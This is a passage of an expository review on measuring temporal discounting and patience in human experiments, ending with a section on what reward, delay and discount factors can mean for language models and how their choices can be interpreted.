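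They prefer a third explanation, that people judge a delay against the other delays on offer. In a task where the longest delay is 64 seconds, 30 seconds seems long. In support of this, the students were more likely to accept a delay in seconds in the first four trials of that task than later on, as though seconds still seemed short after a run of questions about days. The effect was small, and the explanations are compatible. Whichever is right, researchers can't predict how long someone will wait at a screen by converting a discount rate measured over days into seconds.

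### When refusing to wait pays better

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between one candy after 5 seconds and three candies after 30 seconds, and each new choice appears as soon as she collects her candy. In ten minutes, she can collect 120 candies by always taking the sooner option or 60 by always waiting for the later one. She would do better to take the sooner option even if she didn't mind waiting at all, but a researcher who fitted a discounting formula to her choices would conclude that she was impatient.

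This reward-rate confound hardly arises with questionnaires about money, because someone who takes $54 today doesn't get the next offer any earlier. In a waiting task, researchers can remove it by padding every trial to the same length. If a 25-second pause follows the single candy, each trial lasts 30 seconds whichever option the person chooses. Ten minutes is then enough for 20 trials, which yield 20 candies if they always take the sooner option and 60 if they always wait.

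Steele and colleagues used a fixed 30-second pause after every reward, which solves part of the problem. With that pause, the options in the example yield about 0.03 and 0.05 candies per second, so waiting now yields candy faster. But the trials still differ in length, since taking one M&M after 5 seconds made a trial last 35 seconds, while taking five after 25 seconds made it last 55. Every session had 25 choices, so someone who wanted to go home had a reason to take the sooner option. The researchers reduced this incentive by not telling participants how their choices affected the length of the session.

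Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal discounting when outcomes are experienced in the moment*, equalised the time more completely. Their 44 participants, all female college students, chose between seeing a photograph immediately with black lines across it and seeing the whole photograph after 1 to 25 seconds. The pictures were mostly of nature, and the participants rated them as less pleasant when the lines covered more of them. After every five choices, a screen labelled "Processing Data" appeared for five seconds plus the total length of the waits the participant had just declined. The researchers did not add this time after each impatient choice because an immediate pause might have felt like a punishment. They also told participants that their choices would not affect the length of the task or the number of photographs.

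With this padding, most participants still accepted a partly covered picture when the wait for the whole one was long enough. People therefore discount rewards over seconds even when choosing the sooner one saves no time. Three of the 44 always waited and another three nearly always did, so the longest delay, 25 seconds, was too short to show how long those six would wait.

George, Moll and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, gave 226 people 20 minutes to collect as many points as possible online. They added no extra wait after sooner choices to make the trials equally long. The sooner options offered 2 to 8 points after one second, and the later options always offered 12 points after 2 to 16 seconds. Including feedback and the gap between trials, a sooner option took 3.1 seconds and the slowest later option took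 18.1. Choosing 4 points after one second therefore earned about 1.3 points per second, while waiting 16 seconds for 12 points earned about 0.7.

In such a task, a participant who refuses the longest waits may simply be good at collecting points. George and colleagues acknowledge that one could read their task as a measure of performance. They reply that people who had all found the best strategy would have made similar choices, but participants differed widely in their sensitivity to delay. This variation doesn't show that the task measured patience, because participants may have differed in how well they worked out which choices earned the most points.

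*Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* studied the earning rate deliberately. Participants had a limited total time and chose between 5 yen after a shorter wait and 20 yen after a longer one. The study concluded that people can adjust how steeply they discount in order to earn as much as possible. A theoretical paper, *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, explains that how long a person who maximises earnings will wait depends on the rewards and delays around her, so it isn't a personal trait. The paper reserves "impatient" for someone who waits less than would maximise her rate of reward. By that standard, the person who collected 120 candies in ten minutes was not impatient.

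### The Experiential Discounting Task

The best-known waiting task for people is the Experiential Discounting Task, which Reynolds and Schiffbauer introduced in 2004. *Playing a video game is more than mere procrastination* describes a version in which participants chose between a certain, immediate sum, initially 1.5 Norwegian kroner, and a 35 percent chance of receiving 3 kroner after a delay. The certain sum moved up or down after each choice, and its average over the last six choices served as the indifference point. Participants did this for delays of 0, 7 and 14 seconds.

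The element of chance makes the results hard to interpret. A 35 percent chance of 3 kroner is worth 1.05 kroner on average, so someone who dislikes gambling may take the certain sum whatever the delay. The round with no delay gives a baseline for attitudes to risk, but it can't remove the problem entirely, because nearly two-thirds of the waits end with no money, and people may resent those waits more than they would resent waiting for a sure payment.

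Steele and colleagues list this uncertainty as one of three ways these tasks differ from animal experiments. The other two are that the tasks had no pause between choices, which allows reward rate to confound the results, and that they paid in points or money that participants couldn't consume during the session. In the Norwegian version, participants experienced the delays, but the money was hypothetical. The researchers asked them to act as if they would be paid and did not pay them.

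Steele and colleagues report that Smits and colleagues (2013) found that scores on the task agreed poorly with those from a standard hypothetical discounting test and correlated highly with proneness to boredom. The task might therefore measure how quickly people tire of the experiment. Steele and colleagues hoped that their 30-second pause had fixed this, since sensitivity to delay in their own task had a correlation of −0.13 with boredom proneness, which was not significant. But with 50 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.39 to 0.15, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

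Whether boredom invalidates the task depends on what a researcher wants to measure. A measure of boredom in front of a screen doesn't help explain why people save too little for retirement. But boredom is part of what makes waiting unpleasant, so it belongs in a study of how long people will stand in a queue.

Tasks with real waits also seem to detect temporary changes that questionnaires miss. Steele and colleagues cite a study in which methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), made people with ADHD more patient only when they experienced the outcomes of their choices. Patt and colleagues found that participants who felt more anxious on the day were less willing to wait for photographs, but found no such relationship for choices about imagined money. Their evidence is weak because the effect was barely significant (p = 0.049) and appeared only after they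 adjusted for each participant's general level of anxiety.

### Learning about a delay and sitting through it

George and colleagues describe the mismatch between questionnaires and waiting tasks as a description-experience gap. The term comes from research on gambling, in which people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes often choose differently from people who read them. Applied to delays, it can refer to how a person learns about a delay or to whether she then waits through it, and these can vary separately. A person could learn how long an option usually takes without waiting, by pressing a button several times and seeing "10 seconds", "10 seconds" and "60 seconds". She could also read "60 seconds" on a screen and then wait for a minute.

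Lukinova and colleagues' experiment helps separate these because it included a second task with delays in seconds. In that task, the students heard a pulsing tone instead of reading the offer. A higher pitch meant more coins, and a slower pulse meant a longer delay. The students learned the code over several training stages by choosing, waiting and collecting. They then made the same kinds of choices as in the written task, and in both tasks they sat through the delays they chose.

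Learning the delays from experience made little difference. A reward lost half its value after about 21 seconds with tones and 34 seconds with written offers, but this difference did not meet the researchers' standard of evidence. Choices were more erratic with the tones, as one would expect when people have to decode a sound before deciding. The students always did the tone sessions first, so practice could have hidden or exaggerated a difference.

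In their second experiment, Steele and colleagues instead kept the written offers and removed the wait, and choices changed a lot. Together with Lukinova and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that having waited matters more than the form in which people receive the information. But Lukinova and colleagues' written task can't show how people would have answered with no experience of the waits, because the students had already sat through many delays of the same length.

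### Choosing to wait and continuing to wait

In all the waiting tasks described so far, participants can't change their decision once they've made it. Someone who chooses five M&Ms in 25 seconds can't take one instead after ten seconds. In the marshmallow test, an experiment with young children, a child gets two treats if she waits, but she can stop waiting at any moment and eat the one in front of her. Psychologists call this kind of test deferred or delayed gratification.

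The difference can greatly affect how many people end up with the larger reward. Suppose everyone in a group decides to wait 30 seconds, but each person has a 2 percent chance of giving up each second. Only about 55 percent will last the full time. An experimenter who recorded their first decision would count them all as patient, while one who recorded the outcome would count almost half as impatient. *A delay discounting task produces a greater likelihood of waiting than a deferred gratification task*, an experiment published in 2015, reports a difference in this direction in its title.

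The standard discounting formulas don't predict that people will give up partway through a wait. For a person with a hyperbolic k of 0.05 per second, three candies in 30 seconds are worth 3/(1 + 0.05 × 30), or 1.2 candies now, so she would rather wait than take one immediately. After 15 seconds, the three candies are worth about 1.7, and she has even more reason to wait. If she gives up, her discount rate alone can't explain it. The wait may have become more unpleasant than she expected, or she may have begun to doubt how much longer it would last.

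A task in which people choose only once can't measure how well they stick to a decision, even if they sit through the whole delay. A test that keeps the smaller reward within reach during the wait can measure this, but it gives less information about how people trade off amounts against delays. Steele and colleagues note that the marshmallow test gives one result per child, while their own task gave 25 choices per person.

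### Average patience and differences between people

Waiting may change how patient people are on average without changing who is more patient than whom. If real waits made everybody 20 percentage points less likely to choose the larger, later reward than they were on a questionnaire, the average would fall, but people's ranking would stay the same and the two measures could be perfectly correlated. Researchers who want to know whether a questionnaire predicts behaviour in a waiting task therefore have to check both the average and the correlation.

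In Lukinova and colleagues' study, students discounted rewards delayed by seconds more than 10,000 times as steeply as rewards delayed by days, but those who were impatient over seconds also tended to be impatient over days. The correlation was 0.61 between the written tasks about seconds and days, 0.79 between the written and tone tasks about seconds, and 0.40 between the tone task and the written task about days. These correlations are fairly high given how much people's choices vary from one day to another. When the students repeated the same task in a later session, their choices in the two sessions correlated at between 0.66 and 0.82.

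Most other comparisons between questionnaires and waiting tasks have found no relationship. In Patt and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between waiting for photographs and choosing between sums of imagined money was −0.014. With 44 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.3, so this result alone can't rule out a modest correlation. Scores on the Kirby questionnaire did not correlate significantly with choices about candy in either of Steele and colleagues' experiments.

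George and colleagues' experiment is much more informative because it was larger and included an equivalence test planned in advance. They compared sensitivity to delay in the points task with answers to survey questions about imagined money, such as whether to take $213 now or $281 in two years. The correlation was −0.05, with a 90 percent interval from −0.16 to 0.06. This interval extends slightly beyond their planned bounds of ±0.15, so the test failed to show that the correlation was negligible. The result passed with looser bounds of ±0.20, but they applied those only after seeing the first result. Any relationship between the two measures is probably weak.

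Patt and colleagues suggest that the type of reward explains why Lukinova and colleagues found a correlation and they did not. Patt and colleagues' participants enjoyed each photograph as soon as it appeared, while the students in Shanghai saw coins on a screen and got the money at the end of the session. People might then reason about coins as they do about money in a questionnaire, but reason differently about photographs. George and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because their participants collected points, which are no easier to enjoy immediately than coins on a screen, and there was still no correlation.

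A simpler explanation is that Lukinova and colleagues' tasks were much more alike. The students chose between the same numbers of coins, after the same numbers of seconds or days, on the same screen, and their choices could earn them real money in every task. The other researchers changed the reward, the amounts, the time scale and the wording. Lukinova and colleagues also tested another 25 students with plainer written tasks, which looked less like the tone task and used a keyboard instead of a mouse. The correlation between the tone task and the written task with delays in seconds was only 0.42, and they concluded that the similar appearance of the original tasks may have accounted for part of the higher correlation between them.

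Correlations can also be low because a task measures people imprecisely. George and colleagues included trials with an obvious best answer, such as 12 points after 2 seconds or 12 points after 16, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 65 percent of them right. The remaining participants clearly understood the task, but their preferences in it may not have been stable. George and colleagues did not repeat the task on another day to see whether the same people would again be the impatient ones.

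Steele and colleagues suggest that questionnaires and waiting tasks may suit different decisions. People may misjudge how unpleasant a 30-second wait will be, so a task with real waits should predict choices about short waits better than a questionnaire does. A decision about next year is abstract whether or not the money is real, so a questionnaire may resemble it more closely. If they are right, a low correlation between the two measures doesn't make either invalid, but researchers can't use one in place of the other.

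## Whether measured discount rates predict what people do

Experimenters have found that people answer tests of patience similarly whether the money is imagined or paid, so one test can replace the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. A test has predictive validity if it forecasts behaviour outside the test, such as how much someone will save or whether they will smoke. Researchers have to check this against what people actually do, because two tests can agree with each other and still predict behaviour poorly.

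### Money received today need not be spent today

Theories of time preference are about consumption, meaning when people eat, rest, work or enjoy what they have bought. A payment is only a means to these things, and people need not enjoy what it buys on the day they receive it.

Suppose a woman can borrow at 2 percent a month and earn 0.3 percent a month on her savings. If she is offered $100 today or $110 in a month, she should choose the $110 however impatient she is, because she can borrow $107 now, spend it and repay the loan from the $110. If the later payment is only $100.20, she should take the $100 however patient she is, because it would grow to $100.30 in savings. Her patience matters only when the later payment is between $100.30 and $102. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, conclude from this argument that choices about money should reveal only the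 interest rates at which people can borrow and save.

Few people seem to reason this way in experiments. Coller and Williams explained the argument to their participants and told them the market interest rates, but this changed their choices only a little. Augenblick and colleagues' participants discounted money at between 40 and 140 percent a year, far above the interest on most loans. But someone who has never thought about interest rates may still take $20 today and spend it next week, so an experimenter who pays her on the spot doesn't control when she benefits from the money.

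### Present bias over money and over work

Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to schedule unpleasant work, which they can't save or borrow. Their 102 participants at Berkeley spent seven weeks transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows of Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. Everyone who finished received $100 in the last week, however they had divided the work.

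The experiment was a longitudinal test of present bias. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates, so that each task done in week 2 removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from week 3. In week 2, with that week's work due the same day, they made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers. A random draw then decided which choice they had to carry out.

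The 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when choosing in advance. When the day came, they assigned 24.1, about 9 percent fewer. The estimated β was 0.89, meaning they gave work they could leave until next week 11 percent less weight than the same work today. The same people also divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, with immediate payments in cash at the laboratory. For money, β was 0.97, or 0.99 when the researchers used only the three-week delays. The difference between work and money was statistically significant.

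People who were present-biased about work were not especially likely to be present-biased about money. The correlation between the two estimates was −0.05, but with only 75 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.18. When the researchers added data from the later weeks and classified people only as present-biased or not, they found a modest correlation of 0.24. The money questions therefore predicted poorly who would put off work, but the sample is too small to rule out any relationship.

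The work choices did predict who would want to commit in advance. In week 4, participants could raise the chance that their advance schedule would be enforced instead of the one they chose on the day. When this commitment was free, 47 of the 80 took it. Those 47 had earlier cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others. Augenblick and colleagues argue that this counts against other explanations, such as people being busier than they had expected, because those explanations don't account for why people would want to limit their later choices. Demand for commitment was weak, since 91 percent preferred to keep their flexibility when commitment cost 25 cents.

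Cerrone et al. (2026), in *Estimating Present Bias and Sophistication over Effort and Money*, found a similar gap over three days. About 115 people recruited online chose how much to type at various piece rates, knowing that every payment would arrive on the third day. They chose 14 percent more tasks for future days than for the current day. The estimates of β were 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money, and the estimates for money did not differ significantly from 1.

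*How Soon is Now?*, however, found present bias for money, with a β of 0.90 to 0.92, in an experiment that sent payments to the phones of 494 people in Kenya. The bias appeared only when the money arrived right after the session, not at the end of the day. Augenblick and colleagues also paid immediately, in cash, but found almost no present bias. The Kenyan participants may have had more urgent uses for the money or fewer ways to borrow, but neither experiment tested this.

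The chance that a choice will count may matter too. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made in advance had a 1 percent chance of being carried out, and each choice made on the day had a 9 percent chance. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when they were certain to have to do the work they chose. If this holds generally, experiments that carry out one choice picked at random understate how much people put off work. The agreement between choices about imagined money and choices about potentially real money would then not help predict choices about work that people know they will have to do.

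### A lump sum or an annuity

The largest real choice economists have used to estimate discount rates came from the United States military. In the early 1990s, it offered service members money to leave before they qualified for a pension, as either a lump sum or a series of annual payments. Warner and Pleeter (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, analysed the decisions of more than 65,000 people who made this choice.

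Francis (1993) gives the terms of the lump sum and the annuity in *An Analysis of Personal Discount Rates*, a report for the Army. The lump sum was 15 percent of annual base pay multiplied by years of service. The annuity paid 2.5 percent of annual base pay multiplied by years of service, each year for twice as long as the person had served. A soldier with $20,000 in annual base pay and ten years of service could choose either $30,000 at once or $5,000 a year for 20 years, which totals $100,000.

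The break-even rate is the discount rate at which the two offers are worth the same. For this soldier, it is about 19 percent if the first annual payment arrives on departure. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the annuity would have a present value of about $57,000, nearly twice the lump sum. Warner and Pleeter put the break-even rate above 17 percent across the programme. Most people took the lump sum anyway, which saved the government $1.7 billion. In the Army, according to Francis, 93 percent of enlisted soldiers and 57 percent of officers took the lump sum.

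In December 1991, before these choices, the Army surveyed soldiers on what single payment they would accept to leave, and what annual payment for life, adjusted for inflation. A soldier who named $50,000 and $10,000 a year had a discount rate of about 20 percent. The average rate was 24.4 percent for enlisted soldiers and 15.9 percent for officers, so the average officer should have preferred the annuity.

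Individual rates varied widely around these averages, though. If stated rates followed a bell curve with the standard deviations that Francis reports, about two-thirds of enlisted soldiers and two-fifths of officers would have had rates above 19 percent. In both groups, a larger share than this took the lump sum. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the survey. The real annuity was not adjusted for inflation, and a version of the question without an inflation adjustment gave rates two to three percentage points higher. Those who left may also have been shorter of cash than those who stayed.

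Francis matched 491 people's survey answers to their later decisions. All of them left with one of the two payments, and 87 percent had said they would accept at least one of the offers described in the survey. Francis took this as evidence that the answers were honest, but it mostly shows that these people had said they would leave for money and then did. A stricter test is whether those who took the lump sum had said yes to a lump sum and no to the annuity. About 45 percent of enlisted soldiers and 60 percent of officers had. This test is also imperfect because the survey described a more generous lump sum and let people accept several offers.

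*Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness* (Simon, Warner and Pleeter, 2015) found much lower discount rates in a later military programme, which offered a choice between $30,000 immediately and a more generous pension. People's choices implied rates of about 7 percent for enlisted personnel and 2 to 4.3 percent for officers. They chose in their fifteenth year of service, while they had a salary and years to prepare for retirement, whereas people in the earlier programme were about to leave their jobs. A discount rate measured with real money therefore may not carry over to another decision, even within the same institution.

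### Saving, smoking and exercise

In *Individual Laboratory-Measured Discount Rates Predict Field Behavior*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) measured the discount rates of 555 people and then asked them about everyday behaviours, including exercise and smoking. No single behaviour had a correlation above 0.28 with the discount rate, and many correlations were close to zero. Yet the discount rate predicted behaviour at least as well as any other variable they recorded, including age, sex and education.

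Combining several behaviours into one score raised the correlations to between 0.09 and 0.38. Whether a person exercises depends on her patience, but also on her health, working hours and distance from a park. Most of these other influences differ from one behaviour to the next, so they partly cancel in an average. If 12 behaviours each correlate at 0.10 with patience and at 0.08 with one another, their average correlates with patience at about 0.25.

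A later survey used more behaviours and stricter comparisons. In 2013 and 2014, 1,308 Americans answered 12 questions about hypothetical money twice, about four and a half months apart. They also reported on 36 behaviours that the researchers chose because their consequences come later. Patience was significantly correlated with 20 of the 36, but in a sample this large, a correlation of 0.06 is enough for significance. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.07. The highest, 0.31, was with paying off credit card balances in full.

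Imprecise measurement explains little of why these correlations are weak. Because everyone answered twice, the researchers could estimate how much random error had lowered each correlation, and correcting for it raised the median only to 0.10. Patience ranked in the middle of 16 predictors, below age, extraversion and a questionnaire about impulsiveness.

The researchers also asked 55 academics who study time preference to guess the correlations. The academics' average guess was 0.11, and the true average was 0.08. They predicted fairly well which correlations would be larger, but they significantly overestimated 16 of the 36 and underestimated six.

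### What such a correlation predicts for one person

The square of a correlation is the share of the differences between people that a straight-line prediction accounts for. The last column of the table gives the chance that the more patient of two randomly chosen people also scores higher on the behaviour, for instance by exercising more, assuming both measures follow bell curves.

| | Correlation | Share of variance | Bets won |
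|---|---|---|---|
| Median behaviour in the 36-behaviour survey | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% |
| Highest single behaviour in Chabris and colleagues | 0.28 | 8% | 59% |
| Highest combined score in Chabris and colleagues | 0.38 | 14% | 62% |

Even with a correlation of 0.28, knowing someone's discount rate reduces the typical error in predicting their behaviour by only about 4 percent. A questionnaire like this is therefore too inaccurate to use for deciding whether a particular applicant will repay a loan.

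The same correlation of 0.28 can be useful for groups. People who are one standard deviation more patient than average will score, on average, 0.28 standard deviations higher on the behaviour, a difference that a health service could easily detect by comparing thousands of patients. But the correlation doesn't show that making people more patient would change what they do.

### Income, credit, trust and habit

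A defender of the questionnaire can reply that even a perfect measure of patience would correlate only weakly with everyday behaviour, because behaviour has many other causes. A patient person on a low income may save nothing, and one who can't get a cheap loan may buy an inefficient fridge. Someone who distrusts banks may have no savings account. A smoker may care a great deal about her health in 20 years and still smoke because she is addicted.

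This is a good reason not to treat a correlation of 0.07 as proof that the questionnaire measures nothing. But the same influences also affect answers to the questionnaire. A person with an overdue bill has reason to take the money now, whatever her general attitude to waiting. Francis found that Black officers had higher stated discount rates than white officers, 20.8 percent against 15.0 percent, and suggested that they had less access to credit. He had no direct measure of credit access, so this is a conjecture, but it illustrates how a discount rate can partly reflect the terms on which people can borrow.

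Shared causes of this kind can make a correlation too high as well as too low. *Good Things for Those Who Wait* (Hampton, Asadi and Olson, 2018) found a correlation of 0.23 between income and the value that 2,564 people placed on an imagined $1,000 due in a year. Patience may help people earn more, for instance by keeping them in education, but a high income also makes it easier to wait for $1,000. In the survey of 36 behaviours, patience still predicted half of them after the researchers allowed for 15 other characteristics. Those characteristics did not include the person's own income, which was one of the 36 behaviours.

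If the questionnaire does measure something real, it should be better at predicting behaviours that resemble its questions. The same survey offers some support for this. Patience correlated at 0.27 with a combined score for financial behaviour, but only at 0.16 for health and 0.15 for personal habits. The weaker correlations may come partly from using questions about money to predict behaviours such as diet or exercise. The questionnaire would still be poor at predicting which of a clinic's patients will give up smoking, whether because of its own flaws or because many other things keep people smoking.

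## What reward and delay can mean for a language model

In the human experiments, researchers could make a reward real by handing over money or sweets, and a delay real by keeping people waiting. It isn't obvious how to do either with a language model. A model has no bank account, and if a program pauses for an hour before asking it the next question, the model can't detect the pause unless the program mentions it.

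A model's behavior depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once people are using the model. The context is the text the model works from, including what it has already written. The model uses both to calculate a probability for each possible next token. A reward or a delay can therefore affect a model by changing its weights, its context, or the actions open to it later.

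### What could count as a reward

Most discounting questions for models offer a choice between two sums of money, such as $100 now or $120 in a year. Nobody pays the chosen sum, and choosing the $120 only adds a few words to the model's context. A researcher could send the money to a charity or to the person using the model, but it would then be real for the recipient, and the model would be like an adviser whose client gets paid.

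Points announced in the context ("You now have 160 points") can affect what a model does next, especially if someone has asked it to collect them. In that case, the instruction explains much of the model's behavior. Suppose a researcher tells a model to finish with as many points as possible, and waiting doesn't lose it any points. The model should then choose 100 points later over 99 now, but this choice would show that it can follow the instruction, not that it is patient.

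Developers may use a task score, such as the share of software tests a model's code passes, to decide which model to release. But the score may have no effect on the model during the task, because researchers often calculate it after the last action and never show it to the model.

Resources are more like the food in an animal experiment. They matter for agents, which are models that act through a program, such as by running searches or placing orders. In *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), agents bought equipment within a fixed budget, and the program rejected any plan that exceeded it. A larger budget would have let the agents carry out plans they otherwise couldn't.

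However, resources raise the same problem as money does in human experiments, because an agent doesn't have to use them when it gets them. If an agent can't run any searches until step 20, it makes no difference whether it receives its search allowance at step 1 or step 15. If it can use resources immediately to earn more, it may do best to take fewer now instead of more later, even if it places no value on speed.

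The signal used in training has the most lasting effect. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score may never appear in the context, and the attempt is usually over by the time the weights change. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a model trained this way will not come to value the score for its own sake. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the routines that led it to find and pick up rubbish, without necessarily making it care about reward. Critics reply that a model that understood its training could score highest by aiming at the score itself, so training might favour models that do. Either way, a model that scored well for patient choices in training may go on making them when its choices are no longer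 scored.

### What could count as a delay

An environment is a program that takes a model's actions, changes its own state, and returns observations and rewards. Each round of this is a step. Delay for an agent is usually measured in steps, though several other units are possible.

| Delay | What happens before the reward | What waiting uses up |
|---|---|---|
| "30 minutes", named in a question | Nothing | Nothing |
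| 1,000 tokens | The model reads or writes more text | Computation and room in the context |
| 10 steps | Ten rounds of action and observation | Actions the model could have used for something else |
| An hour by the clock | The program pauses | Nothing, unless the task has a deadline or changes in the meantime |
| A later episode | One run ends and another begins | The current run's chance to benefit |

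The wording of a stated delay can affect a model's choice even though no time passes. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) gave delays as numbers of days where possible, because "in a year" brings in associations with the calendar that "in 365 days" does not. Delays measured in tokens have a related problem, because the model has to read or write something during the delay, and that text may influence its next choice.

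People and models differ most in how clock time affects them. Someone who waits 30 seconds for a sweet can get bored during the wait. A model gets the same context whether the program calls it again after 30 seconds or 30 days, so it calculates the same probabilities. The program could add the elapsed time to the context, but this would only be another description of a delay.

A reward in a later episode goes to a run that may have no record of the wait. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) began every episode of the games in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* with a fresh context so that nothing carried over. Fish and colleagues' agents also started each of their 100 periods in a new chat session, but they could write notes to read in later periods. Without notes, a model that gives up points so that a later run can have more is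 arguably being generous to another run of the same model, and it is unclear whether to call that patience.

Steps within a single context are therefore the closest equivalent to the delays people sit through. They come between the choice and the reward, leave a record, and can use up actions. Calling such a delay "experienced" doesn't imply that the model feels anything while it waits.

### Whose patience does an answer describe?

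A model asked whether it would rather have $60 now or $100 in a year could give the answer a typical person would give, the answer that would suit its user, or an answer that reflects how the model tends to act. A researcher can't tell from the answer alone which of these it is.

There is good evidence that models copy what they read about people. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that the currencies had exactly the same value, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, or the reverse. The models then chose between a safe sum in one currency and a gamble that paid 10 of one or 10 of the other. They took the safe sum more often when it was in the currency people preferred, though less so when this cost them more.

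The models also favoured the more popular currency when they had read only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. People would have that preference even if the two currencies were worth the same, so it isn't evidence that Tenits are worth more. These are older models, and the experiment used gambles rather than delays. But researchers have published many human answers to discounting questions, so models have had ample opportunity to learn how people usually answer.

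Some researchers present the choice as one that a user faces. Fish and colleagues' prompt begins "You're making a choice for a user", and *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* has the user describe two offers and ask which to take. The right answer depends on facts the prompt leaves out, such as whether the user has an overdue bill. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model given an incomplete instruction must still settle the trade-off, and ask whose preferences it then imposes. They studied choices between investments and found that all twelve models were averse to risk by default, but to different degrees.

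Giving a model a role can also change its choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Two of them, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Both leaned towards later payments when told to be a finance minister and towards sooner ones when told to be a person living through a disaster.

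When told to act as an AI, these two models again tended to prefer later payments. Mazyaki and colleagues concluded that the models consider themselves future-oriented. But "an AI" is also a role, and the models may have been repeating what people write about AI.

A model can still have a disposition of its own, in the modest sense of a pattern that persists when the wording changes and no particular person is mentioned. A researcher can look for one by asking the same question about "you", "a user" and "most people". If the indifference point is the same each time, the answer may reflect a general tendency of the model, or it may be a human answer that the model gives regardless of the question. Observing how the model acts can help distinguish between these explanations.

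### The discount factor used in training

Reinforcement learning algorithms have a discount factor too, usually written γ. It works like δ, with one step as the period, and determines how much credit an action gets for rewards that arrive later. With a γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for about 37 percent of its full value.

γ is a setting of the training algorithm, not a measure of the trained model's patience. A model trained with γ set to 0.7 may well take 6 points now over 10 points two steps later in its training environment, because the later reward is discounted to 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 points. It will not necessarily show the same preference when asked about dollars and months, where it can draw on what people have written. A γ of 1 does not guarantee patience either. If every training task ended within 20 steps, the model was never trained to wait 50 steps for a reward.

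Mazyaki and colleagues' results show that the discount factor inferred from a model's choices can differ widely from the γ used in its training. Their list of choices could measure discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, and the two reasoning models came close to covering that range, depending on whether the prompt told them to be present-oriented or future-oriented. The models' weights, and whatever γ their developers had used in training, did not change between prompts.

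### Why a model might take the sooner reward

A model that takes the sooner reward may be discounting the later one. It may also have failed to plan far enough ahead, doubted that the later reward would come, misunderstood the rules or chosen at random. The choice alone can't show which of these explanations is right. Economists call this an identification problem.

In this small decision tree, discounting and short planning lead to the same act:

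```
Step 1
├── take the coins: 6 points now, nothing later
└── open the door: nothing now
      Step 2
      ├── turn back: nothing
      └── walk on: nothing now, 10 points at step 3
```

A model that considers every step but has a discount factor δ of 0.7 per step values the 10 points at 4.9, so it takes the coins. A model that doesn't discount but looks only one step ahead compares 6 points with nothing, so it also takes the coins.

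Raising the final reward to 100 points makes the discounter and the short planner choose differently. The discounter now values the reward at 49 and opens the door, while the short planner still takes the coins because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to count the reward behind the door.

This doesn't work if the discounting is steep enough. With a δ below about 0.24, even 100 points two steps away are worth less than 6 now. Abels and colleagues note that a δ of zero is equivalent to planning one step ahead. If the discounting might be this steep, the researcher could keep the reward at 10 points and put a sign on the door saying that walking on leads to 10 points at step 3. A model that took the coins only because it hadn't worked this out should now open the door, but a discounter should still take the coins.

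Doubt is harder to tell apart from discounting. If a model expects a 30 percent chance at each step that the episode will end early, it values the 10 points at 10 × 0.7², or 4.9 again. Raising the reward changes its value equally under both explanations. Experience may help distinguish them, because after the later reward has arrived 20 times out of 20, a model that doubted it would arrive should be more willing to wait, while a model that only discounts for delay has no reason to change.

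A model that misunderstands a choice can appear impatient or patient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. When they set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model still picked the ten-year option about half the time, and they traced this to the order of the options, so it would have been wrong to count those choices as patient. Several larger commercial models chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

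A model that discounts future rewards should choose the later reward less often as the delay grows and more often as the extra reward grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not follow this pattern. Fish and colleagues tested competence more directly by telling the model what interest rate the user wanted it to apply and checking whether its choices followed that rate. If a model can't apply a rate it has been given, there is little reason to think its other choices reflect one. Fish and colleagues also scored reliability by measuring how closely all of a model's choices fitted a single rate.

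How randomly a language model chooses depends partly on a setting called temperature. Programs usually pick a model's next token at random according to its probabilities, and temperature controls how often the less likely tokens get picked. Buchanan and Foster show that, for one-token answers, this sampling is mathematically the same as a standard economic model in which a chooser adds random noise to the value of each option. If a language model's internal scores for "wait" and "take it now" differ by 1 in favour of waiting, it waits 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. A researcher who only counted the later choices would conclude that lowering the temperature had made the model more patient, even though its scores had not changed.

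The indifference point avoids this problem, because a model picks two options with equal scores equally often at any temperature. But Buchanan and Foster also found that moving an option within the list could change the value a model gave it. This changed which option the model ranked higher only when the two were close in value, as they are near an indifference point.

### A matched comparison

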